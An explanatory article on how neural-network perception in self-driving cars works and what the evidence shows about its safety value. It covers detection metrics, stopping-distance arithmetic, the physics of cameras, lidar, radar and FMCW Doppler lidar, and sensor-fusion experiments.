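# How machine learning perception supports safety in autonomous vehicles, and what the evidence shows

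## What perception does in a self-driving car and why late detection causes crashes

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, at least on some roads and in some conditions. To do this, it needs a constantly updated description of its surroundings, including where other vehicles are and how fast they are moving, whether someone is about to walk into the road, where the lane runs, and what color the traffic light is. Perception is the part of the driving system that builds this description from sensor data. Engineers now build most of it with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

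Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) write in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* that "an undetected pedestrian is a pedestrian the planner will not brake for". The planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed. Even so, it is hard to judge whether a particular system makes a car safer, because people often conflate three claims: that a detector scores well on a benchmark, that better perception prevents crashes, and that a driverless fleet crashes less than human drivers do. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. A detector with a top score may be too slow for a moving car, and a fleet may crash less because of low speeds and cautious planning.

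### From the curb to the brakes

Suppose a car is driving on a city street at 50 km/h. About 21 meters ahead, a person standing on the curb, about two meters to the side of the car's path, starts to cross at 1.4 m/s, a normal walking pace. After 1.5 seconds, the person will be in the car's path, and the car will have reached the same spot unless it has braked.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which the response passes through a chain of modules. Cameras record images, lidar measures distance with laser light and returns a cloud of 3D points, and radar picks up radio echoes. A localization module works out where the car is on its map. Perception must then pick out the few pixels and points, among millions, that belong to the pedestrian. It reports that the object is a person, how far ahead and to the side the person is, and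 that they are moving left at 1.4 m/s. Prediction forecasts where that person will be in the next several seconds. The planner compares the forecast with the car's intended path, finds that the two cross, and picks a new trajectory, in this case a hard stop. Control turns the trajectory into brake pressure.

Every stage after perception relies on the objects that perception reports. If perception locates a pedestrian correctly but wrongly reports a speed of zero, the prediction stage forecasts that the person will wait at the curb, and this forecast does not cause the planner to brake. Each stage also takes time, during which a car traveling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 meters every second.

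### What the networks look for, and how they learn it

Classification assigns a label, such as pedestrian or bus, to an image or part of one. Detection also locates each object by drawing a box around it, with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For driving, the box has to be three-dimensional, giving the object's size in meters, its position and orientation relative to the car, and usually its velocity. Segmentation labels every pixel or lidar point, which suits things that do not fit in a box, like the road surface. Tracking links detections of the same object over time, so the system can work out how a person at the curb is moving. Lane and signal recognition covers lane lines, road edges, traffic lights and signs, which determine where the car may go. Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception*, also count localization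 as perception.

A weakness in one perception task can impair the others. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The perception system had detected her, but according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), it kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which delayed the braking.

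Before deep learning, engineers chose by hand which visual features (edges, outlines, textures) a program should use to recognize an object. A modern network learns the features itself. People first draw a box around every object of interest in recorded drives. The network has millions of internal numbers, called weights, which start at arbitrary values, so its first boxes are useless. A loss function measures how far those boxes are from the human ones, and a training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network's boxes line up with the human ones, and the developers test it on recordings kept out of training.

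The public dataset nuScenes shows how much labor labeling takes. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from drives in Boston and Singapore, and expert annotators marked every object in 23 classes twice per second of recording. They drew 1.4 million boxes for about five and a half hours of driving. Companies now automate part of this work. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses "auto-labelers" to sort new driving data before retraining, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

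This training method has two limitations. First, the network trains on far more examples of common objects than rare ones. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many boxes as the least common. Second, a conventional detector can report only the classes on its list. Deniz and Koçyiğit point out that a detector trained on ten classes cannot report an eleventh at all, and that road debris belongs to no class. Newer models that accept free-text names relax this limit but lose some accuracy.

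### Modular and end-to-end systems

In a modular system, engineers build each stage separately and connect the stages through fixed interfaces, such as a list of boxes around detected objects. This makes faults easier to find, because if the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the list. However, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to planning, and that a simplified list discards information from the sensor data.

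An end-to-end system learns the whole process of turning sensor data into a trajectory, or even into steering and braking commands. Training adjusts every layer to reduce the error in the final driving decision, so the network learns to represent the scene in whatever way helps the driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two training phases. The network first imitates recorded human driving, then uses reinforcement learning to practice rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, with rewards for outcomes like wider safety margins. Guan and colleagues also count systems as end-to-end if they still produce objects and maps along the way, as long as the developers train those parts toward the final plan.

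Companies disagree about how far to merge perception with driving decisions. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that go directly from raw sensor data to steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo began with separate networks for pedestrians, cars and lights and has merged them into fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid model that is trained as a whole but still outputs explicit objects and road elements. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it.

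Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that claim, and its posts give no figures for the systems it rejected. Nebot and Berrio Perez, by contrast, report that end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular ones by 2024–2025. The two approaches may also differ less than this disagreement suggests. According to *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, Waymo's language-model component resembles what Tesla and Wayve describe.

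Testers can score perception by itself only if the system produces a list of detected objects that they can inspect. Otherwise they can score only the driving, and after a crash it is much harder to tell whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and chose the wrong maneuver.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

How much a perception error matters also depends on whether a human is there to catch it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the commonly used levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. In Level 2 driver assistance, the system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise at all times. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2, even though it can handle most of a city trip. Level 4 systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, operate with no human driver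 in the vehicle.

A Level 4 system only has to work within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its developers designed it. For example, Waymo's Austin service started in 2025 inside a fixed area that the company gradually expanded. Developers can make the system safer by choosing a domain that excludes conditions in which its perception is weak. Because a crash record covers only that domain, good results on city streets in Phoenix are little evidence that the system would be safe on a snowy highway.

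Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision. SAE International notes that carmakers may fit crash-avoidance features like this to vehicles at any level of automation. In a car with a human driver, a missed detection by the emergency brake leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without one, while a false detection can stop the car in moving traffic for no reason. In a driverless car, a missed detection can be fatal because there is no driver to brake instead. Developers could therefore reasonably tune the same detector to reduce false detections in an emergency brake and missed detections in a driverless car.

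### How a benchmark scores a detector

Researchers score a detector by running it on recordings in which people have already drawn a box around every object, then comparing its boxes with theirs. They usually judge whether a predicted box is correct by its intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This score ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives 0.5 as the widely used cut-off and 0.75 as a stricter one for uses such as driving.

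A predicted box that matches no real object is a false detection, and a real object without a matching box is a missed detection. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on how confident a detection must be before it counts. Take a test with five pedestrians, for which a detector returns six boxes:

| Box, by confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
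|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no (a signpost) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.50 | yes | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 0.30 | no (a shadow) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.85, the detector makes no false detections but misses three people out of five. At 0.4, it misses one person and reports one signpost as a person. Average precision summarizes the table in one number. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each correct box here adds 0.20 to recall, so the area is 0.20 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.80) = 0.71. Benchmarks smooth the curve in slightly different ways. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precisions for all object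 classes.

The same position error lowers the overlap score more for a small object than for a large one. If a detector places a car 1.8 meters wide 0.6 meters too far to one side, the overlap score is 0.5. The same error on a pedestrian 0.6 meters wide gives a score of zero, as if the detector had reported nothing. For this reason, Caesar and colleagues match boxes in nuScenes by the distance between their centers and average the results over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters.

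mAP penalizes imprecise boxes as well as missed objects, so the 0.596 that one lidar detector tested by Deniz and Koçyiğit scores on nuScenes does not mean that it overlooks 40% of road users. In their own experiment, imprecise boxes lowered the score more than missed objects did. They used a model that outlines objects in camera images from text prompts, and turned the outlines into 3D boxes by fitting them to lidar points, with no 3D training. The image model found and correctly named 84% of the objects in range, but the full system scored only 0.298 mAP. When the researchers kept its detections but used the box geometry of a trained detector, the score rose to 0.413.

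Average precision leaves out much that matters to a driver. It averages over all confidence thresholds, but a car uses only one at a time. The score is 0.71 whether the missed fifth pedestrian in the table is standing on a distant sidewalk or stepping off the curb just in front of the car. Standard scoring also compares each detection with the input frame, however long the detector took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) proposed comparing the detector's latest output with the actual scene at that moment, so that slow output counts as wrong.

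### The stopping sum

More than 5,300 pedestrians died in US traffic in 2015. Detwiller and Gabler write in *Potential Reduction in Pedestrian Collisions with an Autonomous Vehicle* that what an automated car can do about such a collision depends on how early the car detects it.

A car's stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes bite and the distance it covers while braking. For speed v, delay t and deceleration a:

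d = v·t + v²/(2a)

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) states that the delay before braking includes the time perception takes. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a half-second delay and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car travels 6.9 meters before it starts to slow and 13.8 meters while braking, about 21 meters in all. It stops just short of the pedestrian who stepped off the curb.

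Now let the detection come half a second later. The car uses up another 6.9 meters at full speed and has only 6.8 meters left in which to brake. It hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. For a car that would otherwise just have stopped, the impact speed is √(2·a·v·Δt), where Δt is the extra delay:

| Extra delay | Distance left for braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.8 m | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 12.4 m | 16 km/h |
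| 0.2 s | 11.0 m | 22 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.8 m | 35 km/h |
| 1.0 s | none | 50 km/h |

The first tenth of a second does the most damage, because a braking car sheds most of its speed in the last few meters.

Half a second is a fair assumption for the software's basic delay. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Passing messages between programs took about 369 of those milliseconds. They cut the total to 290 milliseconds by replacing the message system, without changing the neural networks. At 64 km/h, this shortens an emergency stop by 4.1 meters.

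Production cars can be slower. *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems* (Taylor, 2024) reports tests in which ten cars built between 2019 and 2022 were driven at a pedestrian dummy that emerged from behind a fence. The median time from when half the dummy was visible until full braking was 1.17 seconds, with a range from 0.76 to 1.97. In 12 of 207 runs, all involving the same two cars, the car did not brake at all. Perception does not account for all of the delay, because the times include the build-up of brake pressure and a system may also be designed to delay braking until only full braking would be enough. With a delay of 1.17 seconds, the car in the example would need about 30 meters to stop.

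Delay harms steering as well. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, added artificial delay to a camera-only driving network in a simulator. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the network completed more than 90% of its routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 it completed almost no routes. A car at city speed travels less than three meters in 200 milliseconds, so longer stopping distances alone probably do not explain the failures. The network was also steering from outdated images, and it issued commands less often in the runs with longer delays. The experiment used only twelve runs per setting. He and Shi's vehicle ran with more than twice the 150-millisecond delay, so that threshold is specific to this network and is weak evidence about self-driving cars in general.

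The calculation also shows why an error count is a poor guide to danger. Suppose perception updates ten times a second and misses a pedestrian in five frames. If those frames are scattered over a minute, tracking fills the gaps and nothing happens. If they are the first five after the pedestrian steps off the curb, they add up to the half-second delay in the table and the car hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h, even though recall is the same in both cases.

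The pedestrian's distance matters as much as the delay. If the pedestrian had stepped out 40 meters ahead, the car would have stopped with 12 meters to spare despite the same half-second lapse. At 10 meters, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 44 km/h even with no extra delay in detection. At higher speeds, the car must detect hazards from farther away. It needs about 69 meters to stop from 100 km/h, but the nuScenes benchmark scores detection of pedestrians only out to 40 meters and of vehicles only out to 50. The type of error also matters. Mistaking a van for a truck rarely changes the braking, but placing a pedestrian one meter too far to the side can put that person outside the car's predicted path. Detecting a pedestrian who isn't there can cause an emergency stop in front of the car behind.

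A car can also gain time by slowing down. A chapter in the book *Autonomes Fahren* gives the maximum speed at which a car can still stop for anyone who steps off a curb three meters to its side. The limit is about 20 km/h for a human driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s², and about 40 km/h for an automated car that reacts in half the time and brakes at 7 m/s². If the planner slows the car beside a row of parked cars, a slower detector provides the same protection. This is one reason why a low crash rate does not by itself show that a car has good perception.

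## What cameras, lidar and radar measure, and what Doppler adds

To brake for a pedestrian at the curb, a car must detect the person and estimate their distance, speed and direction of movement. No sensor in common use measures all of this. Cameras record appearance, lidar measures distance, and radar measures distance and speed but only roughly measures an object's direction from the car. Perception software has to infer what the sensors don't measure, and many of its errors come from these gaps.

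### Cameras

A camera measures how much light of each color arrives from each direction. It is the only one of the three sensors that can tell a red traffic light from a green one, and it samples the scene most densely. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) presents a highway dataset from the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics and Princeton University. The cameras used for the dataset spread 3,848 columns of pixels over 52.8 degrees. At 200 meters, one pixel covers about 5 centimeters, so a pedestrian is roughly a dozen pixels wide.

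A camera image does not record distance, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same. A network can estimate depth from a single image using learned cues, such as the usual size of a car or the point where its wheels meet the road. With two cameras side by side, it can also triangulate depth from how far an object shifts between the two images. That shift shrinks with distance, so at long range an error of a fraction of a pixel changes the depth estimate by many meters. On the TruckDrive dataset, one of the best single-image networks had an average depth error of 2.7 meters within 50 meters and 28 meters at 150 to 250 meters. With two cameras 1.57 meters apart, the best average error at the longer range was still 20 meters.

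Poor depth estimates make it hard to locate an object even when the camera shows it clearly. At 150 to 250 meters, the best 2D detector, which only had to draw boxes in the image, scored 43% mean average precision (mAP). A camera-only detector that had to place boxes in 3D scored 0.33%, and a lidar detector scored 22%. The 2D and 3D scores are not strictly comparable, and Ghilotti and colleagues note that the camera networks used images shrunk threefold to fit computing limits, so the optics explain only part of the gap. Within 50 meters, the camera-only detector outscored the lidar detector, 36% to 30%. Whether cameras alone are enough for a self-driving car therefore depends on how far ahead it must see, as well as on light and weather.

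### Pulsed lidar

Pulsed lidar sends out a short flash of laser light and times its return. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. Light takes 667 nanoseconds to reach an object 100 meters away and come back, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimeters. Unlike a camera's depth error, this error hardly grows with distance.

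Lidar returns fewer points from objects that are farther away. The short-range lidars on the TruckDrive truck take 2,048 measurements per turn on each of up to 128 lines. At 100 meters, neighboring points are about 30 centimeters apart horizontally and, if the 128 lines span 45 degrees, about 60 centimeters apart vertically. A pedestrian at that distance returns five or six points. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than ten points per object beyond about 150 meters. A single sweep also doesn't measure speed, so a person standing at the curb and a person stepping off it can look the same.

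### Radar

Automotive radar typically uses radio waves of about 77 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimeters. It measures distance well. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) explains that the smallest difference in distance a radar can resolve depends only on the width of the frequency band it sweeps, and that a 1-gigahertz band can resolve a difference of 15 centimeters. Radar also measures Doppler velocity, which is an object's speed toward or away from the sensor.

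Radar measures angle poorly. An antenna's angular blur is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so a 10-centimeter antenna blurs directions over about two degrees. At 100 meters that is 4 meters, wider than a lane. Such a radar can show that an object at that distance is closing at 15 m/s, but not which lane it is in. Newer imaging radars, often sold as "4D", combine many antennas to sharpen the angles and add height. According to Narasimhan and colleagues, they still produce a hundred to a thousand times fewer points per frame than lidar.

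### How FMCW lidar measures distance and speed together

Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar applies the radar method to laser light. Piggott (2020) derives how it works in *Understanding the physics of coherent LiDAR*. The laser shines continuously while its frequency rises at a steady rate, in a sweep called a chirp. Most of the light goes out to the scene, and a small part stays in the sensor as a reference. By the time an echo returns, the laser has moved on to a higher frequency, so the echo's frequency is lower than the reference's by an amount proportional to the distance. Where the two beams overlap on a detector, their combined brightness rises and falls at the difference between their frequencies, called the beat frequency.

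Suppose the laser climbs by 1 gigahertz in 10 microseconds. While light travels to a stationary object 100 meters away and back, the laser climbs by 66.7 megahertz, and that is the beat frequency. If the object is moving toward or away from the sensor, its echo also carries a Doppler shift:

shift = 2 × speed ÷ wavelength

The factor of 2 is there because the motion shifts the light's frequency once on the way out and again on the way back. At 1,550 nanometers, a common wavelength for these sensors, a speed of 10 m/s shifts the frequency by about 12.9 megahertz.

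One chirp cannot separate the two effects. A beat of 53.8 megahertz could come from an object at 100 meters approaching at 10 m/s, or from a stationary one at 81 meters. The sensor therefore follows each rising chirp with a falling one. During the rising chirp, the echo's frequency is below the reference, and the approach narrows the gap to 66.7 − 12.9 = 53.8 megahertz. During the falling chirp, the echo is above the reference, and the approach widens the gap to 79.6 megahertz. The average of the two gives the distance, and half their difference gives the speed. With c for the speed of light, r for the chirp rate and λ for the wavelength:

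distance = c × (f_rising + f_falling) ÷ 4r

approach speed = λ × (f_falling − f_rising) ÷ 4

The method can fail at close range. At 10 meters, the distance alone produces a beat of 6.7 megahertz, which is less than the Doppler shift of an object closing at 10 m/s. A simple receiver records the size of the frequency difference but not its sign, so it reads 6.2 and 19.6 megahertz, and the formulas give a distance of 19 meters and a speed of 5 m/s. *Pockels Laser Directly Driving Ultrafast Optical Metrology* (2024) states that both values are wrong whenever the Doppler shift exceeds the beat caused by distance. This is common in traffic. It happens, for example, when a car drives at 36 km/h toward a stationary object 10 meters ahead.

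A steeper chirp corrects the error at 10 meters but raises the beat frequency of distant objects. According to *FMCW Lidar Beyond Nyquist by Instantaneous Frequency Fitting* (2026), the standard method fails when the beat frequency exceeds half the electronics' sampling rate. Even with the chirp in the example, an echo from 400 meters requires more than 530 million samples per second. A receiver that also records the sign of the frequency difference avoids the close-range error but needs extra optics.

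A laser can measure speed much faster than radar can. To measure speed to within 0.1 m/s, a sensor must observe the wave for about the wavelength divided by 0.2 m/s, which is 8 microseconds for the laser and 19 milliseconds for a 77-gigahertz radar. LIDAR Magazine's *Blackmore Leads the Way with FM Lidar for AV Applications*, written by a co-founder of the lidar maker Blackmore, makes much the same comparison, which the physics supports. The article's claim of "single-photon sensitivity" is less well supported. Piggott traces the phrase to a formula in which the signal-to-noise ratio equals the number of photons detected, and points out that reliable detection takes several dozen. FMCW lidar can collect only light that matches a single narrow beam shape, so a larger lens does not necessarily bring in more signal. In return, it ignores nearly all light at other frequencies, including sunlight.

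### The blind spot for crossing motion

The formula gives only motion along the line of sight. An object moving at speed v, at an angle θ to that line, has a Doppler velocity of v × cos θ, which is zero at a right angle. The pedestrian from the stopping example stands 21 meters ahead and 2 meters to the side, and walks toward the car's path at 1.4 m/s. Only 0.13 m/s of that is motion toward the car, so the light shifts by about 0.17 megahertz, compared with 1.8 megahertz for someone walking straight at the sensor. The shift falls to zero as the pedestrian reaches the middle of the car's path, so Doppler velocity barely distinguishes a person crossing directly in front of the car from a stationary object such as a lamp post.

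Large crossing objects are easier to detect with Doppler. When a 12-meter bus crosses at 10 m/s and its middle is 20 meters directly ahead of the sensor, its front recedes at 2.9 m/s and its rear approaches at the same speed. This leaves a clear pattern even though the middle shows no motion. A pedestrian is too narrow to produce this pattern. Narasimhan and colleagues built a simple detector that ignores points moving at less than 0.7 m/s along the line of sight, and it found almost no pedestrians.

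The measured speed also includes the car's own motion. At 50 km/h, a parked car straight ahead appears to approach at 13.9 m/s, so the software has to subtract the car's motion from the speed measured at every point. In *POD* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a lidar detector scored 65.8 for pedestrians without velocity, 74.0 with corrected velocity and only 52.8 with the raw values. The car's own motion probably also inflates a figure in *AevaScenes*, which reports that 97% of the points on labeled objects have a line-of-sight speed above 0.5 m/s. Those objects include poles and traffic signs, which do not move.

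A conventional system estimates speed by comparing an object's position in successive frames. This works in every direction, including sideways, but small position errors cause large speed errors. If each position is off by 10 centimeters and the frames are a tenth of a second apart, the speed is off by about 1.4 m/s, which is as much as the pedestrian's walking speed. Averaging over several frames reduces the error but takes time. Five lidar frames span half a second, and in the stopping example a delay of that length turned a safe stop into a 35 km/h impact. The full delay applies only to objects that have just come into view, because the system already has earlier frames of everything else.

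Comparing successive frames complements Doppler by supplying the sideways motion that Doppler does not measure. But *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) finds that most imaging-radar methods use the Doppler velocity as if it were the object's complete motion.

### Experiments with and without Doppler

In May 2026, *4DLidarOpen* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues) introduced a dataset from Tsinghua University and the lidar maker Hesai. Their test car carried a forward-facing FMCW lidar, four conventional lidars and five cameras through Beijing. People labeled 225 scenes, covering about 15 kilometers of driving, and software labeled 2,000 more. The researchers trained the same detector on data from each of three lidars, then did the same with SparseDrive, an end-to-end network that forecasts other road users' movements and plans the car's own path. The table gives SparseDrive's errors three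 seconds ahead, counting the best of six proposed paths.

| Lidar | Detection (mAP) | Forecast error | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state, no velocity | 69.6 | 2.87 m | 0.95 m |
| Rotating, no velocity | 64.9 | 3.61 m | 1.01 m |
| FMCW, with velocity | 63.6 | 2.58 m | 0.79 m |

The FMCW lidar came last in detection, largely because of traffic cones, on which it scored 36 against 66 for the solid-state lidar. It came first in forecasting and planning, which Qian and colleagues credit to its velocity measurements. However, the three lidars also differ in scan pattern and point density, and the comparison doesn't include the FMCW lidar without its velocity measurements. The network never drove the car, and the planning error measures only how far its proposed path ends from where the human driver went.

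Two other experiments in the paper do isolate velocity, by giving the detector the FMCW points with and without it. Adding velocity raised average precision for pedestrians from 17.6 to 48.3 and mAP over all classes from 21.6 to 28.8. These scores are hard to interpret, because the same sensor and detector reach 63.6 mAP in the main comparison and the paper does not explain the difference. The 31-point gain for pedestrians probably overstates the benefit, because the baseline is so weak. In *POD*, which has several of the same researchers and a much stronger baseline, corrected velocity added 8 points for pedestrians and almost nothing for cars, and lowered the score for vans by 2 points.

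In the other experiment, three networks predicted how far each patch of the scene would move in one second. Adding velocity data reduced the error for fast-moving patches in all three, for example from 1.25 to 1.08 meters in the simplest network. The best result for fast motion, 0.996 meters, came from the solid-state lidar without velocity, so a dense set of points can apparently make up for a lack of Doppler.

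Qian and colleagues also staged a few hazards. With Doppler, the system was one frame faster to detect a person darting out and four frames faster to detect an electric bicycle. At ten frames a second, one frame is 0.1 seconds, which could matter a great deal, since a delay that long meant an impact at 16 km/h in the stopping example. But these are single, chosen demonstrations, so they cannot establish how often Doppler would help.

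*AevaScenes* provides the better test. Four of its five authors work for Aeva, which makes the lidar, but the data are public and the design is sound. The researchers trained four detectors with and without Doppler velocity, on one frame and on five, keeping all other settings the same. The table averages the scores of the four detectors.

| Average precision | One frame | One frame + Doppler | Five frames | Five frames + Doppler |
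|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving vehicles, 200–400 m | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Moving vehicles, 0–100 m | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| All pedestrians, 0–100 m | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Moving pedestrians, 0–100 m | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The detector performed better on distant vehicles with one frame that included Doppler velocity than with five frames that didn't. Adding four older frames to the Doppler data lowered the average score, probably because stacking frames smears fast-moving objects. For closer vehicles, one Doppler frame worked about as well as five frames without Doppler, and adding Doppler to five frames helped little.

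Doppler helped least with detecting pedestrians near the car. With five frames, adding Doppler made no difference on average to how well the detectors found pedestrians within 100 meters. Scores for moving pedestrians are lower, presumably because a detector must also distinguish walking people from people standing still. The detectors did this far better with five frames than with Doppler, and adding Doppler to the five frames lowered the score for three of the four detectors. These results are to be expected, given Doppler's blind spot and how slowly people walk.

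Doppler consistently improved motion estimates. In TransFusion, one of the four detectors, adding Doppler to a single frame cut the average speed error for moving vehicles from 5.7 to 1.8 m/s, the same error as with five frames and no Doppler. But appending velocity to the input made labeling every lidar point by class less accurate, lowering the overall score from 41.7 to 39.7 in one network and from 49.1 to 44.3 in another.

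How much the long-range gain matters depends on the vehicle. Narasimhan and colleagues argue that a car at 60 mph needs to detect obstacles 400 meters ahead, which gives it about 15 seconds to respond. The car in the stopping example needs 69 meters to stop from 100 km/h, so its emergency braking depends on ranges where Doppler added little beyond what five frames already provided. Ghilotti and colleagues estimate that a fully loaded truck needs 150 to 200 meters to stop from 120 km/h. The truck also benefits from detecting a slow vehicle from well beyond that distance.

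Doppler velocity from radar appears to help tracking more than detection. In *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?*, Xie, Lisus and Barfoot (2026) used a rotating radar that completes only four scans a second, so a vehicle at 20 m/s moves 5 meters between scans. They first used Doppler to correct distortions in the radar image caused by the car's own motion. Of the two detectors they tested, one improved from 65.1 to 67.5 mAP under a strict overlap rule, and the other changed by no more than the random variation between training runs.

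They then gave each newly detected vehicle a starting speed from its Doppler shift, while the comparison tracker assumed that every new vehicle was standing still. The Doppler speeds raised tracking accuracy, which penalizes missed vehicles, false ones and confused identities, from 76.9 to 90.5 with correct boxes and from 32.2 to 42.6 with boxes from the better detector. Almost all the benefit came in fast traffic. The gain would probably be smaller in a typical self-driving car, because assuming that a new vehicle on a highway is stationary is a poor starting point, and a lidar with ten frames a second leaves shorter gaps between frames.

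### Makers' claims and the missing crash data

Makers of Doppler lidar claim more than these experiments support. In Physics World's *Doppler effect lights up future of self-driving cars*, Randy Reibel of Blackmore says that such sensors "are safer for self-driving applications". *FMCW lidar for autonomous vehicles* (Benko, Kadlec and colleagues, 2021), an abstract Reibel co-wrote for the self-driving company Aurora, states that velocity on every point allows faster perception, tracking and classification. Neither source gives data on driving safety. Physics World also reports a speed accuracy of 0.1 m/s for Blackmore's sensor, which is physically plausible but does not show how well a car using it would avoid crashes.

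None of the Doppler experiments reports crash data. *DPNet* (2025) describes earlier Doppler lidar research as limited to perception on recorded data, where nothing the system does can change what happens next. Isolating Doppler's effect on crashes would require two fleets that drive the same roads with the same software and differ only in whether they use the velocity measurements. Without that comparison, a low crash rate in a fleet with Doppler lidar would be weak evidence that Doppler prevents crashes.

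### Combining the sensors

Sensor fusion can happen at several stages. One option is to combine the raw data before any detector runs, for example by projecting each lidar point into the camera image and giving it the color of the pixel it lands on. The detector then has all the raw data, but a small misalignment can give a pedestrian's points the color of the wall behind. Ghilotti and colleagues therefore align their sensors to within 0.015 degrees, or 5 centimeters at 200 meters, and synchronize them to within 5 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 m/s still moves 15 centimeters.

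A second option is to fuse learned features, the lists of numbers that a network computes to describe each part of its input. Many designs place these features in a shared bird's-eye view, a grid laid over the ground around the car. Lidar and radar features go directly into the correct cells because their positions are known. Camera features need a depth estimate first, so an error in depth puts them in the wrong cell. In *SFGFusion* (2025), for instance, the network estimates the depth of object surfaces and uses it to place image features in the grid, then combines them with features from imaging radar. A detector uses the combined grid to draw boxes around objects.

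The grid needs much more computation at long range, because doubling the range quadruples the number of cells. One planning network on TruckDrive had to use cells 1.25 meters wide, about twice the width of a pedestrian, to cover an area 250 meters on a side. *Sparse4D-Radar* (2026) avoids a full grid by keeping features only for candidate objects. It also compares the Doppler velocity of nearby radar points with each candidate's predicted speed.

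The gain from fusing features depends heavily on which sensor the system already has. In *RLG-TPV* (2026), removing radar from a camera-radar detector and retraining it cut mAP by 35.5%, while removing earlier frames cut it by 11.5%. On TruckDrive, a detector that fused lidar and cameras scored 26.5% mAP, compared with 25.2% for a lidar-only one. Camera systems gain much more mAP from a sensor that measures distance than lidar systems gain from cameras, but mAP for 3D boxes does not measure whether a system can read a traffic light.

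The third option is to detect objects separately with each sensor and then merge the lists. Engineers can inspect each list, but the merging step cannot use weak evidence that the individual detectors have already discarded. *CLOCs-R* (2026) combines finished camera and lidar detections and adds radar measurements. Radar raised average precision by 0.003 to 0.009, depending on the measure and distance, and the low end of one confidence interval was zero. Computing the radar features took between 4 and 61 milliseconds per frame in unoptimized code, so the slower versions would add a noticeable delay for a very small gain in accuracy. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that fusion of imaging radar with both cameras and lidar is less developed than other combinations, so later designs may do better.

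Average precision may also understate what radar contributes. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) merged detections already made from each sensor's data on a race car, and tested the system with sensors removed one at a time. Lidar mattered most for estimating position, while radar improved the speed estimates, which ordinary average precision does not measure.

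Cameras can detect nearby objects that other sensors miss, so a system that trusted cameras for recognition and lidar for everything nearby would miss some of them. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared which sensor's detector found each of 400,000 labeled objects in three public datasets. Only the camera found 16.8% of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Objects that only the camera found were most common at 10 to 30 meters, a range that designers usually leave to lidar.

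Fusion can also keep a system working when one sensor fails, if developers train for it. The network in *MambaFusion* (2026), trained with sensors randomly switched off, kept 85% of its mAP without any cameras and 67% without lidar. mAP does not show which objects the detector stopped detecting, so the test cannot support the paper's conclusion that the system preserves "essential safety margins".

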